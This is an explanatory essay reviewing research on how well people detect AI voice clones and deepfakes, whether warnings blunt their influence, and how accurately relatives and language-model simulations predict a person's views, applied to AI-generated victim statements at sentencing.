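If somebody forged a recording of Daniel agreeing to a replica, Marta might have to judge by ear whether it was real. Psychologists have measured how often people get that kind of judgement right. Other experiments test whether a warning stops viewers from relying on a synthetic video, and whether relatives or software can predict a particular person's answers. Few of these experiments involved judges and many used invented cases, so applying their results to a sentencing requires some care.

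### Detecting synthetic voices and video

Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to sort 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages into authentic and AI-generated. Overall, participants did slightly worse than chance. They scored at chance on images and audio, where they too readily accepted AI-generated items, and below chance on video and text, where they too readily dismissed authentic ones. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reproduces the abstract.

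Someone who can't tell the difference should get about half the answers right, so a lower score suggests that participants relied on misleading signs. For example, they may have treated a stilted sentence as proof that a machine wrote it. The result also depends on the 28 items, since a few misleading ones could lower the average.

Other researchers have found people to be better at detecting fakes. In Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, participants detected both AI-generated faces and voices at rates better than chance. University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026) describes a study in which people could not identify fake photographs but were better than software at spotting fake videos. The studies used different fakes, so there is no single rate at which people detect them.

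The most useful findings for courts from Wang, Cerrone and Sevier are that legal training gave no advantage and that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants were most confident about the kind of material they judged least accurately. A judge therefore has little reason to rely on feeling sure that a clip is genuine.

The best evidence on voices comes from Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 speakers, each from only two recordings. In the first test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener judged them to be the same person 83% of the time. The figure was 11% for two different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't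 just answering "same" every time.

In the second test, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. At those rates, if half the recordings are clones, a listener who says a voice is real will be right about 63% of the time, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

These listeners were strangers to the speakers, and the clips averaged about five seconds. Priya has known Owen for years and has a whole voicemail, so she might notice a phrase he would never use. But the federal rules also accept a voice identification from someone who has heard the speaker only once or twice, and that witness is much more like these listeners. Cloning has probably improved since the experiment. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*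 reports that clones sounded as realistic as recordings of people.

Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would make the party offering a disputed item prove that it is probably authentic once the opponent gives a "specific, articulable basis" for suspecting AI. The opponent's initial burden seems lower than under draft Rule 901(c), and Owen's phone records would easily meet it.

### Warnings on a deepfake confession

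The Pelkey video included a disclosure that it was AI, so Judge Lang didn't have to detect that. The appeals court thought that no disclaimer could cure the error. Experiments can measure how much a video still influences people after a warning, but they can't settle whether a disclaimer can cure a legal error.

In Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, participants watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit taking a bribe. The researchers had filmed one actor and swapped in another man's face. Some participants first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". Others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's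 guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with zero meaning it was impossible to say.

The table gives results from the second of their three experiments, which had 275 participants in seven groups.

| Video | Warning | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession drowned out | None | −0.29 | 10.4% |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 86.5% |
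| Deepfake | General | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Real | None | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Real | General | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Real | Specific, and false | 1.29 | 65.8% |

The specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect on the guilt rating, measured against the control group. But nearly half of the people who received the warning still relied on the confession.

Some participants may not have believed the warning, so the researchers also looked at those who said they knew the video was fake. In the first experiment, 28 of these 52 people (54%) still concluded from the video that Carter was guilty. In the third, which used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, 15 of 30 did the same. These groups are small, but they most closely match Lang, who accepted that he was watching AI and still found the forgiveness genuine.

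Both warnings also reduced belief in the real video. A general lesson about deepfakes makes people doubt whatever they see next, including a genuine recording. This supports the federal judge's decision not to let the defence show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the set-up may have confused people. Carter was a fictional man in a fictional deepfake, but the experimenters asked participants whether he had committed a crime. A participant might reasonably have treated the confession as part of the story, as a filmgoer accepts that a character is guilty. Nothing in the written explanations suggested this, but the researchers do not rule it out.

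The warning also differed from the Pelkey disclaimer. Participants learned that the video showed something that had not happened, whereas the Pelkey replica said that it was AI and that it was accurate. A judge has less reason to discount a replica after a disclaimer like that one. But he also has a legitimate reason to give the content some weight, because a sister who knew the victim wrote it, while nobody who knew John Carter could have written his confession.

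### A synthetic witness in a criminal case

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments that more closely resembled a court case, each with 1,250 British participants. Participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run, including a written statement about the harm to the victim and her family. Most then watched a synthetic woman say she had seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, driving the car. Some first saw a warning that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was therefore likely to be false.

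Participants who received the warning thought Whittaker less likely to be guilty than those who didn't, but more likely than the control group, which had read only the briefing. The second experiment added a voiceover that introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the video's effect.

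The reputation should not have mattered to anyone who fully accepted the warning, because a woman who never made the accusation can't have lied about it. But the warning said only that the content was *likely* to be false, so it wasn't irrational to keep some suspicion of Whittaker.

The control groups in both studies never heard the accusation, so the experiments can't separate the effect of a lifelike speaker from the effect of the words. That is the distinction that would matter most if Stacey Wales reads her script aloud at the new sentencing. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) did compare formats. Its 443 participants learned about invented political scandals from a deepfake video, synthetic audio or plain text. The deepfakes created false memories, but they were not consistently more effective than the text.

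That result weakens the claim that a moving face has a special influence on viewers. The participants had no reason to grieve for anyone, though, so a replica of a dead man could still have more influence than text. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting effect on beliefs or memories after the researchers explained the deception. By contrast, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to a politician's reputation. A thorough explanation may work better than a short label, and a sentencing judge has time for one.

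### Victim impact statements, jurors and judges

Researchers have studied ordinary victim impact statements for much longer. A systematic review, *The impact of victim impact statements on legal decisions*, covered 31 experiments and five studies of criminal case files, and concluded that it was too early to say whether the statements have a systematic effect. Most of the experiments concerned the death penalty, so they are a poor guide to how the statements affect the length of a prison sentence.

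Later work suggests that a statement's content does matter. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* (Skorinko, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments with a total of 881 mock jurors. Statements describing severe effects on the victims generally led to harsher views of the defendant than statements describing mild ones, and in the fourth experiment they also led to more death sentences. Jurors may properly take greater harm into account, so these results don't show that emotion distorted their judgement.

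Reactions to emotion also depend on the audience. In *Gender, emotionality, and victim impact statements*, 715 people read a description of a crime and a statement that varied in its emotional content. Men and women differed in how emotional they found the statement and how severely they rated the punishment. More empathetic readers found it more credible. Two judges watching the same replica could likewise respond differently.

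Mock jurors are usually members of the public who read or watch a short account of a case and know that nobody will go to prison. A judge has heard many grieving families, works within a legal range and usually has to explain the sentence. Those differences should make judges less easily swayed, but they can still be influenced. In 2005 Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski published experiments in which American judges could disregard some kinds of inadmissible information but not others. *Being in two minds*, a study of Dutch courts, cites earlier evidence that magistrates' attitudes change when the victim is present. The juror experiments are therefore a good reason to worry about judges, but nobody can use them to estimate how many months a replica adds to a sentence.

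None of these experiments tested an openly synthetic victim. Spearing and colleagues come closest, but their speaker was an accuser, and they used the label to tell viewers to distrust her. A better test would be to give judges the same case file and one of three statements. In the first, the victim's sister describes his beliefs in her own words. In the second, she reads a script written as if he were speaking, and in the third, a labelled replica of him delivers that script. Comparing the first two would show the effect of writing as the victim, and comparing the last two would show the effect of adding his face and voice.

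Such a test is feasible. Spearing and colleagues calculated that 250 people per group would be enough to detect a small effect. The 931 federal judges who answered the Federal Judicial Center's survey on deepfakes would have been enough for three groups of about 310.

### Relatives who predict a patient's choices

The best evidence on whether families know what someone would say comes from hospitals. Researchers ask a patient which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, such as a coma after a stroke, then ask a relative to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues covered 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and *surrogates* (people who decide on a patient's behalf) and 19,526 pairs of answers.

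*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates guessed correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than those assigned by law. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a similar later figure, a median of 71% across studies of dementia planning, with a range from 33% to 100%.

Even these percentages can overstate how well relatives know a patient's wishes. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and relatives considered treatments for a stroke. In one scenario the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and the relatives predicted 96% of the answers correctly. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always said yes would have been right more often than the relatives. Across all the scenarios, relatives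 agreed with patients 76.5% of the time. *Kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. A kappa of one means perfect agreement, zero means no better than chance, and a negative figure means worse than chance.

Evidence is mixed on whether families predict better when they have discussed the subject. Earlier discussion made no significant difference in the 2006 review, but the dementia review includes a small 1994 study of 50 pairs in which discussion was associated with clearly better predictions. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such talks seem mainly to make relatives less likely to answer that they don't know. Relatives in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* said that past conversations gave them confidence, but they could not entirely put their own wishes aside.

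Viktor and Elena each remember a real conversation with Daniel, and that memory makes them sure. A judge should consider what Daniel said in those conversations and give much less weight to how certain his brother and sister are.

### Simulating a thousand people

A language model might do better than a grieving relative, since it can read everything a person wrote and has no wishes of its own to set aside. The best-known test began in 2024 with Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, in which an AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered survey questions and played games for real money. The researchers gave a model what each person had said and asked it to answer other questions as that person.

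The first version became famous for an accuracy of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this means the model was 85% as accurate as the participants were at repeating their own answers, not that it got 85% of the answers right. The researchers had asked everyone the same questions again two weeks later, because people don't answer surveys consistently.

The researchers have since rerun the test on Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. These are the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

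| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer every time | 59.3% |
| Model given only demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these simulations was about 92% as accurate as the participants themselves. On the same scale, predicting the most common answer for everyone would score about 75%. The interviews and surveys helped, but much of the score comes from people often giving the same answers.

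The interviews and surveys didn't help the model predict what participants would do in the games, which tested whether they would share money, trust a stranger or cooperate when they could gain by not doing so. On a scale from zero to one, the average error was 0.27 when the model had only demographic details and 0.29 when it also had the interview and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value without showing how they act when something is at stake. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells simulations of people, so they are unlikely to have exaggerated this weakness.

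### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that has a detailed record of one person and answers as that person. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited back people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. These people took part in 19 studies on new topics, with 164 measured outcomes, and their twins answered the same questions.

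Peng and colleagues scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin scored 0.833. Twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.746 for a model given only demographic details. Using more than 500 answers from each person improved the score by 0.002 over demographic details alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

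The twins did somewhat better at ranking people, such as telling which of two participants felt more strongly about something. The average correlation between twins and their humans was 0.20, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.145 for the demographic version. Several newer models gave similar results.

Park and colleagues got better results partly because their interviews covered many of the same topics as their survey. They removed duplicate questions, but the interviews still revealed the answers to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. The later project asked participants about topics that their earlier answers might not have covered. Similarly, a dead man's earlier statements might not cover his opinion of the person who killed him, unless that person had threatened him before.

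Later tests show modest progress. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced the full survey transcript with a representation that picked out the relevant answers, and exact matches rose from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) is closer to the case of Rosa's son, because its models predicted people's personality scores from text those people had written. Many of the models made predictions close to what they would have guessed about anyone. The paper warns that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured an individual.

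### Why forgiveness is harder to predict

A survey question comes with a short list of answers, and a model that picks the wrong one may still be close. The Pelkey family had no such list to choose from, and forgiveness can be partial or conditional, or it can come and go. It is coherent to forgive an offender and still want him to serve every day of his sentence, or not to forgive him and want him to serve less.

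Survey researchers can also assume that a person's views will be much the same in two weeks. The public defender Jennifer Sellitti pointed out that a shooting may change the views that a relative or a model is trying to predict. If it does, a prediction based on an accurate record of what the person believed before the crime would be wrong.

The errors may also lean in one direction. Peng and colleagues found that twins were less accurate on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and there were signs that they chose that answer too often. Twins were also more likely than their humans to believe that people are fair and can be trusted. A chatbot writing as a murder victim might therefore make him more gracious than he was. A family may do the same, since few people want to attribute a petty or vengeful speech to a relative who has recently died.

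Forgiving someone is also a decision. Wales recognised this when she left "I forgive you" out of her script. Even if a perfect model had predicted that Pelkey would forgive Horcasitas, Pelkey would still not have forgiven him.

Researchers could get closer to the question by studying survivors of serious attacks, some of whom will have described their views on punishment in an earlier survey. A relative and a model could each predict what the survivor now thinks of the attacker, and the survivor could judge how accurate each prediction was. The study would still leave out victims who died, but it would test predictions about the right kind of event.

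### Five claims on one page

Suppose Marta's page makes five factual claims about what Daniel would think. He would want the driver to get treatment, he would want a short sentence, he would want to meet the driver one day, he would not blame the bar that served him, and he would want his own conviction mentioned in court. Suppose also that she has a 68% chance of being right about each, the average for surrogates in the 2006 review. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are right is

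0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 ≈ 0.145,

or about 15%. She would get 3.4 of the five right on average, but there would be an 85% chance of at least one mistake somewhere on the page.

This is a hard test to pass. If Marta matched the 72.8% accuracy of the best prompted simulation of survey answers, her chance of a perfect page would be about 20%. People repeated their own survey answers 79.5% of the time, and at that rate the chance would still be only about 32%, so Daniel himself might not have written the same page twice.

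The five claims are probably not independent, because they all come from one person's understanding of one man. Marta will probably be right about several of them if she knows Daniel well, and may be wrong about several if she has misread him. If half of all widows were right 88% of the time and the other half 48% of the time, the average would still be 68%, but the chance of getting all five claims right would rise to about 28%. If the claims were always all right or all wrong, that chance would be 68%.

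The claims are also linked by their subject. A man who wants the driver to get treatment is more likely to want a short sentence. But a writer can easily rely too much on this link, because real people are less consistent than portraits of them. In Park and colleagues' data, the average correlation between two of a person's survey answers was 0.12, compared with 0.21 in the simulations that used interviews and surveys. Marta might make Daniel merciful on all five points when he was merciful on three.

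The 68% comes from choices about ventilators and resuscitation, so the figure for her page could be higher or lower, and it surely differs from line to line. Marta may have heard Daniel say twenty times that drunk drivers need treatment, and be guessing about the bar. If she reads the page herself, the judge can ask her which lines are guesses. In the recording, the clone delivers all five lines in the same steady voice, so the judge can't tell from listening which ones are guesses.
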